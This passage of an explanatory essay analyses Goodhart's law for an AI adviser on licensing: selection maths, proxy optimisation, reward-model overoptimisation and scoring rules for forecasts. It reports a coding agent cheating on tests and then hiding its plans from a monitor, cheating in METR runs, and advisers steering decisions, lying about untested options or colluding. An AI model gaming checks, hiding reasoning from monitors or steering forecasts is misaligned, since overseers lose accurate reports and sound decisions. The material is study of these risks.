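At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more decisions depend on a social statistic, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid private contractors by how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what pupils knew, and the pupils also got worse teaching. Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it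 was anecdotal.

Under Goodhart's law, officials who based licences on the number of incidents should expect a weaker link between incidents and catastrophe than past data showed. Under Campbell's law, developers might also become less safe, for example by spending money on lawyers to reclassify incidents instead of on engineers.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pressure on an indicator can break its link with the goal. Several often occur together.

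The *regressional* form occurs whenever somebody uses an imperfect indicator to pick the option with the best score. Suppose the AI adviser drafts 100 versions of the licensing scheme, and the government adopts the one with the fewest predicted incidents. That version is probably better than average, but its predicted number of incidents is probably too low.

The *extremal* form occurs when pressure pushes an indicator beyond the range in which people observed its link with the goal. Countries that report 50 serious incidents a year may be safer than countries that report 100, but a country that reports none may have developers who have stopped reporting. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage the wind does.

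In the *causal* form, the government's action breaks the link between the indicator and the outcome. If officials require a filter that blocks the most common minor failures, incidents will fall without any developer becoming more careful, and the incident count will fail the surrogacy condition. Narrowing the definition of "serious" would also lower the count without affecting safety.

The *adversarial* form involves other people with their own goals. Developers who know that officials count domestic incidents could move risky training runs abroad. Rewards can also create more of the problem they were meant to remove. In a well-known but possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if the government paid developers for every dangerous flaw they fixed, some might leave flaws in their systems to fix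 later.

More precise measurement would reduce the regressional form but would do little about developers who move their training runs.

### Choosing the best of many recommendations

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let V be a recommendation's true value, E an independent error, and M the score that the indicator gives it:

M = V + E

Suppose V and E both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero. The expected true value of a recommendation that scores m is then:

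E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(E))

If true value and error have equal variance, half of any high score is error on average. When both variances are 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 recommendations therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 and an expected true value of half that, about 1.77.

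Officials who took the score at face value would expect twice the benefit they were likely to get. They would still do much better than by picking a recommendation at random, which would have an expected value of zero. With a perfect indicator, the expected value would have been 2.51.

The indicator also becomes less useful for comparing the recommendations that remain after selection. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all recommendations but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, so officials who used the same indicator to rank a shortlist would learn rather little.

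Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign, because the correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter but the expected true value keeps rising. They also allow the error to depend on the true value. For a high threshold m, the expected value of the recommendations above it is approximately:

m × (Var(V) + Cov(V, E)) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2Cov(V, E))

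This is always positive if true values vary more than errors do. So with normal distributions, a reasonably good indicator stays useful no matter how strongly officials select on it.

### Rare but very large errors

Errors can follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Financial gains and losses are a standard example.

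An indicator could measure true value perfectly, except that one recommendation in every 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring software. The fault adds a large and unpredictable amount to the score, usually hundreds of points. If any of the recommendations being compared has triggered the fault, one of those will have the highest score, and its true value will be about average.

| Recommendations compared | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with the rare fault |
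|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

*Expected true value of the recommendation with the highest score. A random choice would give zero.*

The faulty indicator is the better choice for comparing 100 recommendations, but it is worthless for comparing 10,000. Testing it on 100 past recommendations would probably not reveal the fault, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would have triggered it.

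Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the score threshold for selection rises, the expected true value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options, so extreme selection achieves nothing. The proof assumes that errors are independent of true value, that true value has a finite average, that errors are subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under those conditions, a huge score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent recommendation. They also prove that stricter selection increases expected true value without limit if extreme errors are rare enough, errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

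Stricter selection on an indicator can do harm by losing some of the benefit that milder selection achieved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for true values between 0 and 1 and errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options rises at first, then falls back towards the average. Among the highest scorers, better options tend to have lower scores. This happens because a poor option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

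El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. If an indicator has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, choosing fewer than about the top half of options could do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and choosing only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, a similar rough limit for a correlation of 0.99 is about one option in 50 billion. A high correlation in past data therefore doesn't show how selectively an indicator can safely be used.

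The other sense of harm is that officials end up worse off than if they had chosen at random. This can't happen on average when errors are independent of true value, because a better recommendation is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. It can happen when errors depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, and stricter selection makes the expected result worse without limit.

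El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user. The indicator underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was still 0.8. The version with the highest indicator score, 61,099, had a real value of only 986, while the highest real value available was 56,539. They do not treat such a simple example as strong evidence, but underestimating how addictive content is is a realistic mistake.

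Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine the worst case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In one of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches and ranks three of the four possible settings exactly as people would, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A powerful enough optimiser will choose the crash, although it disagrees with people about only one setting. They prove that such a catastrophic set of values can exist whenever people regard no state as perfect and testing allows even one disagreement. The proof assumes unlimited optimising power and does not estimate how likely a system is to have those values. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard an AI system optimises and not rely entirely on tests before deployment.

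### Effort moves to what officials measure

So far, officials have chosen among fixed recommendations, but rewards also change the work people do. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. When a measured task earns a bonus, workers give up more pay by spending time on the other tasks, so they shift effort away from them.

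Suppose a team has 100 hours to improve the AI adviser. It spends *a* hours forecasting incident counts and *b* hours looking for dangers the counts miss. Officials can score the forecasts but not the search for other dangers. Both tasks are essential, so let the value of the work be √(a × b). An even split gives √(50 × 50) = 50. The government then offers a bonus for accurate incident forecasts. The team now works 120 hours but spends 110 of them on the forecasts, and the value falls to √(110 × 10), or about 33.

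Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer can't measure one of a worker's tasks, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even if the employer can measure another task very accurately. The result holds only if workers put some effort into the unmeasured task without a bonus, and if more effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. It can fail if the tasks support each other, for instance if a team learns where to look for hidden dangers by forecasting incidents. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and offer a bonus only for the measurable ones.

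An AI adviser has limited computing time for each recommendation, and its training reinforces whatever earned a good score. It could therefore neglect unmeasured dangers for much the same reason as the human team.

### Proxies that leave something out

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when pursuing a simplified measure, or proxy, does more harm than good. He starts from a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), in which the value of a situation depends on several features but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point people can improve one feature only by giving up some of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy eventually pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because people can keep raising the proxy by giving up whatever remains of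 those features.

Neth illustrates this with two features, x and y, whose combined true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. In the licensing case, x could be the prevention of ordinary incidents, which officials count, and y could be preparation for rare disasters, which they don't. Suppose both start at 3 and the government maximises x.

| Incident prevention (x) | Disaster preparation (y) | True value (x + y) |
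|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the government uses spare resources, and the country becomes safer. Then the government starts taking resources from disaster preparation, and true value drops below its starting level even as the number of incidents keeps falling.

The starting point affects the result. A country with both features at 2 would gain slightly, from a true value of 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that some omitted feature is above its minimum in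 the best possible situation. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best result, though it may still improve on the present.

Neth prefers these conditions to the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used. Their condition shows harm only if omitted features could fall low enough. It also rules out any scale of value with a worst possible score, although proxies can clearly fail on such scales too.

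He also suggests comparing the loss from using the proxy with the cost of measuring everything that matters. In the example, the best combination has x and y both at 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives a true value of 4.25, a loss of 2.39, so measuring everything is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

The argument is about the end result of maximisation, so officials can't use it to predict how soon the harm begins. The model also leaves out strategic behaviour, such as developers hiding incidents, and applies most directly to proxies that omit features. Neth accepts that proxies often help in the short run. His most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which works only if people can tell when that happens. Teachers may notice that their pupils are learning less, but officials trying to prevent a catastrophe could make one more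 likely for years without seeing any sign of it.

### Evidence from training AI systems

AI researchers have measured this decline directly. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, an AI system that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when a language model is optimized too far for that score. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used these proxies to improve a language model's answers.

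They applied pressure in two ways. One was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. In both, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For choosing the best of many answers, this formula fitted the gold score well:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

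Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would otherwise produce, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score is highest when d = α/(2β), and further selection makes the answers worse. Selecting with larger proxies trained on more data generally led to higher gold scores. The language models were small by current standards, and the gold standard was itself a model of human preferences. The study is therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for when a current system would reach it.

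The decline is puzzling because Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two openly available reward models did not look heavy-tailed. If the errors were also independent of true value, more optimization pressure should have kept raising true value. They suggest that the errors are probably not independent. Whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer, such as a confident tone, may also make the answer worse.

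*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), a later study at OpenAI, found a similar turning point in a more capable system. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained an AI agent to write code that had to pass automated tests. The agent sometimes cheated, for instance by making the program exit before the tests could fail. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second AI system could detect it.

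The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. After a little of this training, the agent cheated less and did more of the work properly. After too much, it still cheated but stopped mentioning its plans, so the monitor missed the cheating. A low number of alerts had been good evidence of honest work until training rewarded the agent for keeping the number low.

### Eleven hours or 270

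Cheating can also make a published capability measure very hard to interpret. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it completes successfully half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Neither rule is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives credit for work the model never did. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one, which is about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. Officials who planned to judge an adviser's forecast by this number would first have to decide how to score cheating,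 and that decision could determine whether the forecast counted as right.

Models may cheat because their training rewards them for passing automated checks, but the two estimates cannot establish the cause. The estimates show that an indicator can become ambiguous even if its definition and tasks stay the same.

### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

People can do similar damage without AI. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports began in 2003, and from the 2006 edition they ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments cared a great deal about the rankings. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Russia had reached 28th by the 2020 edition.

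Some of the reforms behind such rises were real, but the rankings mostly measured rules as written. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the time procedures should take by law, as listed in *Doing Business*, with the time companies reported in surveys. The official figures were a poor guide to what companies experienced. A government could therefore climb the rankings by rewriting a procedure that few companies followed. Similarly, a legislature can pass an AI safety law that changes nobody's conduct.

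The people who compiled the index eventually came under pressure too. A draft of the 2018 edition put China in 85th place, down from 78th the year before. The World Bank was then seeking its members' support for a capital increase. According to a 2021 investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, staff changed China's data under pressure from the bank's leadership, and the final report put the country back in 78th place. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her role. The bank ended the reports in September 2021.

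The World Bank's ranking of China became unreliable without anyone in China having to deceive the Bank. A ministry that both promises to reduce AI incidents and decides which incidents count as serious will face the same temptation the Bank did to adjust its own measure.

### What determines how fast an indicator decays

The strength of selection matters most when errors are rare but large. A government that compares 20 drafts will probably not encounter an error that affects one recommendation in 1,000. Engineers who train an adviser on a million scored recommendations will encounter it about a thousand times, and training will teach the adviser to repeat whatever triggers it.

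An indicator's loss of validity also depends on how much the adviser and its users can influence it. An adviser on AI licensing can do little about the price of hydrogen, so forecasting that price remains a fair test of skill even if everyone knows about the test. An incident count is easier to influence, through reporting rules, definitions and the choice of which developers to inspect. An adviser that can steer the government's decisions may also be able to affect the count.

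An indicator loses validity more slowly when people do not know how officials will score them. Secrecy helps only for a while, however, because every published score reveals something about the scoring rule. A developer that sees its own ratings each month can work out which incidents lower them. An AI adviser in training receives such feedback constantly, so it can adapt to the rule without reading it.

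The remaining influence is how often officials check the indicator against something better. They can't use the long-run outcome, but they could, for example, have independent engineers investigate a few developers in depth to see whether those with low incident counts are more careful. If they check every year, a count can mislead them for at most a year before they have a chance to notice. If they wait for the 2030 review, they may spend four years rewarding the wrong developers. The changes to China's *Doing Business* data affected a report published in October 2017, but the World Bank did not announce that it was looking into irregularities until August 2020.

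Good indicators can still be useful to officials. In the calculation with normal errors, half of the winning score was error, yet choosing the best of 100 recommendations still gave 1.77, compared with zero for a random choice. Gao and colleagues' language models, the country in Neth's example and the coding agent at OpenAI all improved before they got worse. Officials who refused to use any imperfect measure would miss those early gains and probably rely on their own impressions, which people can manipulate too.

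*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will stop tracking its goal, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation. The paper also argues that strong optimisation will plausibly make a proxy work against its goal by default. That claim goes further than the mathematics, in which strong optimisation gives good results for some kinds of error and bad results for others. Researchers rarely know which kind they have.

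An indicator can become unreliable once it is a target, and the risk depends on how the government uses it. If officials use it to choose the best of 20 drafts, and half the variance in the scores is error, they can expect the chosen draft's true value to be about 1.3 standard deviations above average, with little risk that an extreme error decides the choice. Training an AI adviser on the same indicator selects for high scores much more strongly, and the past data that made the indicator look reliable may contain no example of the error the adviser eventually learns to exploit.

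## What scoring does to an AI adviser

After the 2030 review, officials could use the AI adviser's score to choose which system to consult next. Developers could train new advisers on the score, or somebody could tell a working adviser how officials will judge it. These uses put very different amounts of pressure on an indicator, and all of them become harder to manage when the advice changes the result that officials score.

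### Selecting, training and instructing

Choosing among finished systems by their track records applies the least pressure. Picking one of 20 advisers conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. That is far too little to give an adviser an elaborate way of exploiting the score if it did not already have one.

The bigger problem at this stage is luck. Suppose ten equally skilled advisers each answer 50 questions, and an adviser's Brier scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each adviser's average score then has a standard deviation of 0.2 ÷ √50, or about 0.028. If the advisers' luck is independent, the winner will beat the typical score by about 0.044.

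Rankings in forecasting contests can be unstable. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems answer about 50 questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, an AI system built by the company Preseen came third in spring 2026 but was about 40th partway through the summer contest. Only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

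Repeated selection has a stronger effect. If governments drop the worst advisers every year and developers replace them with variants of the best, the result resembles slow training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this kind of economic competition as one way an AI system could come to influence the outcomes it forecasts without anyone training it to. It could also happen if the system searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if habits it learned from historical data work differently once people act on its forecasts.

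Training on the score puts far more pressure on the adviser, because it can change the adviser after every scored answer. If developers train it on questions about past events, its forecasts cannot affect the results, so training does not directly reward steering them. If they train it on the consequences of its own advice, in real use or in a simulation, training rewards any steering that raises its score.

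Telling a deployed adviser how officials will judge it can immediately change its recommendations, even though the system itself stays the same. How much they change depends on how earlier training taught the adviser to treat instructions. Astral Codex Ten suggests taking advantage of this by asking an AI forecaster for the effect of a decision itself, even though nobody can grade the answer, because the AI is not after the user's money. That is sensible if the system has no stake in the result, but less reassuring if its developer trained it to maximise a score that depends on the decision.

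If a government announces that it will choose the adviser with the best record on incident forecasts, developers have a reason to train their systems on incident forecasts. The government's choice then adds 4.3 bits of selection to the millions of rounds of training those systems have already had on the same measure.

### When advice changes the result

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty as long as the forecast does not affect the event. An AI adviser on licensing can affect many of the events that officials use to judge it. For example, officials might score its forecast of whether the country will record fewer than 60 serious AI incidents in 2030 while considering three versions of the licensing scheme.

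| Version | Chance of fewer than 60 recorded incidents | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A: developers must report incidents | 50% | 0.25 |
| B: developers need not report incidents | 95% | 0.0475 |
| C: developers must report, and a wide definition of "serious" applies | 5% | 0.0475 |

An adviser rewarded for a low count gets the best score by recommending version B, whether or not B makes AI safer. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

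Rewarding accuracy instead distorts the advice differently. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is worst at 50% and improves as the event becomes more predictable. The adviser would therefore prefer either B or C to A, and would be indifferent between B and C even though they have opposite effects on the count. Version A might well be the best for the long run, because compulsory reports would help the regulator find dangerous developers, but neither reward takes that into account.

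Steering from A to B improves the adviser's score on this question by about 0.20. In a review of 50 questions, that improves its average by only 0.004, roughly a tenth of the lead that the winner among ten equal advisers had by luck. A government comparing track records would barely reward this steering. But training on thousands of decisions like this one would reward it by 0.20 each time, enough for the adviser to learn a consistent preference for predictable options. The adviser could also gain more in the review if one decision affected many of the questions.

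Hudson gives a medical example in which the most accurate forecast is also the most harmful. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can match the resulting risk, because any figure above 70% brings extra care and cuts the risk to 20%, while any other figure leaves it at 90%. Predicting exactly 70% gives the best expected score. The patients then get no extra care, and the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13.

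Even if the hospital asks for a forecast under each option, as the officials do when they ask about risk with and without licences, the forecaster can still gain by lying about the option it wants the hospital to reject.

| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | True chance of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
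| 90% | 95% | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

*The first row is honest. The second contains a false forecast that nobody ever scores.*

Scoring doesn't penalize the false forecast because the hospital never tries the option it describes. In the licensing case, an adviser could similarly exaggerate a policy's dangers. The government would then reject the policy, so the forecast would never be tested.

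### Always choosing the best-looking option

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this problem is not limited to one scoring rule. They considered a decision-maker who asks one expert to forecast the outcome of each option and always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that this decision-maker picks the best option. A symmetric rule rewards accuracy in the same way whichever outcome occurs, so nobody has to tell the expert which outcomes are good.

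In one example, the expert's forecast for the chosen option is graded with the logarithmic score. The first option has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. If the expert forecasts both honestly, the first option is chosen and the expert's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the expert claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the second is chosen, and the expert's honest forecast for it has an expected score of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.56. The expert scores better by lying because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

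An asymmetric reward can avoid this. If the decision-maker lets the expert choose and rewards it with a share of the benefit, both gain most from the best option. Hudson objects that somebody must first specify how valuable each outcome is, which is hard. In AI policy, the government also cannot observe the benefit until 2100, so it would have to reward an improvement in some intermediate indicator. The adviser would again have a reason to move the indicator instead of reducing the risk.

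### What randomising the decision repairs

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies the same problem with many experts. In a decision market, experts take turns revising a shared forecast for each option, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves on the previous forecast's score. Only forecasts for the chosen option are scored.

In one example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's real chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the only forecast they improved was for A, who wasn't hired. If the expert instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert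 gets paid for correcting A's figure.

Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty are possible only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never take, no result can show which of them is right, so no scoring rule can make honesty strictly better for both.

When every option has some chance, the decision-maker can restore honesty by dividing each score by the probability of the option taken:

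Adjusted score = ordinary score ÷ probability of choosing that option

Consider the versions of the licensing scheme with expected Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.0475. If the government chooses A with 99% probability and B with 1%, the adviser expects:

0.99 × (0.25 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.0475 ÷ 0.01) = 0.2975

Reversing the probabilities gives the same total, so the adviser gains nothing by making B more likely. Lying about A would now hurt too, because a forecast of 20% instead of 50% would raise the expected total to 0.3875.

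Scoring that keeps the adviser honest can produce extreme scores, however. If the government happens to take the option it had a 1% chance of choosing and the adviser's 95% forecast proves wrong, the adjusted score is 0.9025 ÷ 0.01, or about 90. Such scores grow without limit as the probability of choosing the option approaches zero. If scores determine payments, the government's budget therefore limits how small that probability can be for any option. When training an AI adviser, the equivalent problem is a lack of data, because only one decision in 100 would give any feedback about the unlikely option.

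The government must also be willing to take the option it considers worse. If licensing would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 5%, a 1% chance of rejecting it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the expected risk. A 1% chance of abolishing all existing safeguards would be much harder to defend, and a legislature would probably refuse to settle either question by lottery. If it promised to randomise and then refused, the adviser would have no reason to believe the promise next time.

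Randomisation is more realistic for small, repeated decisions, such as which developers to inspect first. Random assignment would also let officials measure the effect of inspections on later conduct. But Chen and colleagues guarantee honesty only when an expert considers each forecast by itself, so an expert who forecasts repeatedly might still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

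### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson proposes asking at least two advisers for forecasts and scoring each by how much it beats the others:

Adviser's joint score = its own accuracy score − the average accuracy score of the other advisers

The scores always add up to zero, so when an option is easier to predict, every adviser's accuracy improves and the improvement cancels out. Two honest advisers would expect a joint score of zero under either version A or version B of the licensing scheme, so neither would gain by steering the government towards B.

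For each option, Hudson's decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast any adviser gives, then chooses the option that looks best on those forecasts. The proof assumes that all advisers know the true probabilities. It considers equilibrium, where no adviser can improve its expected score by changing its own forecasts.

An adviser who reports the true probabilities for every option has an expected score of at least zero, because no other adviser can expect a higher score. Since the advisers' scores add up to zero, each adviser's expected score in equilibrium is exactly zero.

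Suppose one adviser makes a bad option look better than the best one, and the government chooses it. A rival could report the truth about that option without changing the choice, because the government would still follow the more favourable forecast. The rival would expect a positive score, which contradicts the previous step. If instead an adviser makes the best option look worse than it is, a rival could report the truth, get that option chosen, and again expect a positive score. So the government must take the best option, and all advisers must forecast it honestly.

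In the hospital, one forecaster might falsely claim that patients who get extra care have a 95% chance of death, while its rival honestly reports 20%. The hospital would follow the lower figure and give the extra care. The expected Brier score would be 0.7225 for the false forecast and 0.16 for the honest one, so the honest forecaster would score better by 0.5625.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only joint scores of this kind can produce the result, so an ordinary accuracy score is unlikely to have the same effect. The method can handle many options because officials can repeatedly divide them in half and ask which half contains the better choice. A thousand versions of the licensing scheme would require about ten comparisons.

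The versions need enough detail, though, because forecasts could influence the choices they leave open. Hudson compares a careless description to choosing a restaurant without choosing a dish. A forecaster could then predict that the diner will not enjoy the meal, which might lead the diner to order something cheap. If officials ask only about "licensing", forecasts could similarly influence the reporting rules they later adopt.

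Joint scoring strictly rewards honest forecasts only about the option the government takes. Wildly false forecasts about rejected options are risky because a rival may be able to exploit them, but smaller errors can go uncorrected. Officials could therefore learn that licensing is better than the alternative without learning how much better, because the size of the difference depends on both forecasts. One solution is for the government to choose at random among several options. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this approach can exclude any option the government would never accept.

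### Where the proof may fail

The assumption that advisers share the same knowledge matters a lot. Suppose the true chance of meeting an incident target is 70% with licences and 72% with compulsory audits. One adviser knows both figures, while its rival knows the figure for audits but believes the figure for licences is 60%. If both report what they believe, the government chooses audits and neither adviser gains.

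The better-informed adviser could claim 73% for licences, and the government would then choose them. Compared with a perfect forecast, the false claim would lower the adviser's score by 0.03² = 0.0009, while the rival's mistake would lower the rival's score by 0.10² = 0.01. The adviser would gain the difference, 0.0091, by steering the government to the slightly worse option. As long as the rival did not revise its forecast, exaggerating would benefit the adviser whenever the exaggeration was smaller than the rival's error. The harm is limited here, but it could be larger if one adviser knew much more than the other. Hudson leaves unequal knowledge for future research.

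The rule also gives advisers no reason to correct a mistake they share. Two systems trained on the same data might both overlook how licences push training runs abroad, and nobody could detect the mistake from their equal scores. The proof does not cover advisers that care about something besides their scores. Two copies of one model that both preferred less regulation could exaggerate in the same direction, and each would still score zero.

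Hudson tested joint scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences used the models' forecasts to choose an action. The training deliberately let the models learn from how their forecasts affected that choice. Under ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under joint scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both continued to improve.

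A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the choice. Jointly scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than training in which forecasts could no longer affect the choice. The results held with a different scoring rule and with more than two forecasts. They are encouraging evidence about the incentive, but the simulation supplied every outcome immediately, and no language model advised anyone.

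Even perfectly honest advisers would not ensure that the indicator is valid. In the earlier example, a policy prevented 40 incidents but raised the risk of catastrophe. Both advisers could honestly forecast the fall in incidents, and the government could reliably choose that policy because it led to the fewest incidents. Better forecasts would make this mistake more likely.

### AI forecasting records in 2026

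By mid-2026 AI systems had a substantial record on short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten could not clearly separate the best ones from the best human forecasters, but judged them perhaps slightly ahead in finance and slightly behind elsewhere. The blog extrapolated Metaculus results to July 2026 and added an allowance for systems built specifically for forecasting. It estimated that the best AI would score about 31 points and top professionals 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months.

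Some company founders made far more dramatic claims. One told the blog's author that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. People whose systems lost money have less reason to describe them at conferences, so these stories have the same selection problem as a contest winner's score. The Metaculus comparisons are better evidence because unsuccessful systems remain in the results.

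Most of these questions concern events only months away, such as an election or the start of a war. Astral Codex Ten also asked two AI forecasters a longer-range question: whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, which is still sixty years before 2100. One put the chance at 7% and the other at 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on the wording. The AI systems can therefore produce a conventional expert answer in a few minutes, but their agreement with the superforecaster doesn't establish that the answer is right.

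The author reacted differently when the same systems estimated the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. He had hoped for a higher figure and decided the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He may be right, since according to the blog, there is little data on long-term and unusual events. But a government that trusted its adviser's long-range forecasts only when it liked them would gain little from the adviser's track record.

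### A tournament of new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI on a task closer to strategy. The study used 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. About 20 language models read anonymous summaries and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Every pair appeared twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The researchers registered the predictions by early November 2025, before the fundraising ended, so the models could not have learned the results during training.

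They compared the models with 346 managers, whose answers they combined into one ranking, and three investors with MBA training.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
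| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 18.9% |

*Results from Csaszar and colleagues. The last column compares the money raised by each forecaster's top five choices with the money raised by the actual top five.*

The best model clearly outperformed the managers' combined ranking by correlation (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063). That investor's pairwise accuracy is unclear, because the paper gives 67% in its detailed results but roughly 60% in its introduction and discussion.

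The choice of score could change which human forecaster an official would hire. The best investor did much better than the managers on rank correlation, but the managers did much better when scored by the money their top five choices raised, because most of their mistakes were about projects that raised little. For catastrophic risk, an adviser's average accuracy may similarly matter less than whether it identifies the few decisions with very large consequences.

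Picking the best of about 20 models after seeing the results also makes the winner look better than it probably is. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects and got somewhat lower correlations. The models' rankings in the two tests correlated at 0.54, so much of the order changed, though several leading models did well again.

The tournament measured a result only weeks away. Nobody used the models' forecasts to decide which projects to fund, so the models could not influence the outcome. Money raised on Kickstarter is itself an intermediate indicator, since a popular campaign can still lead to a product that fails. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests over longer periods, with competitors who react to one another. An adviser on AI licensing would have to predict such reactions from developers and foreign governments over several decades.

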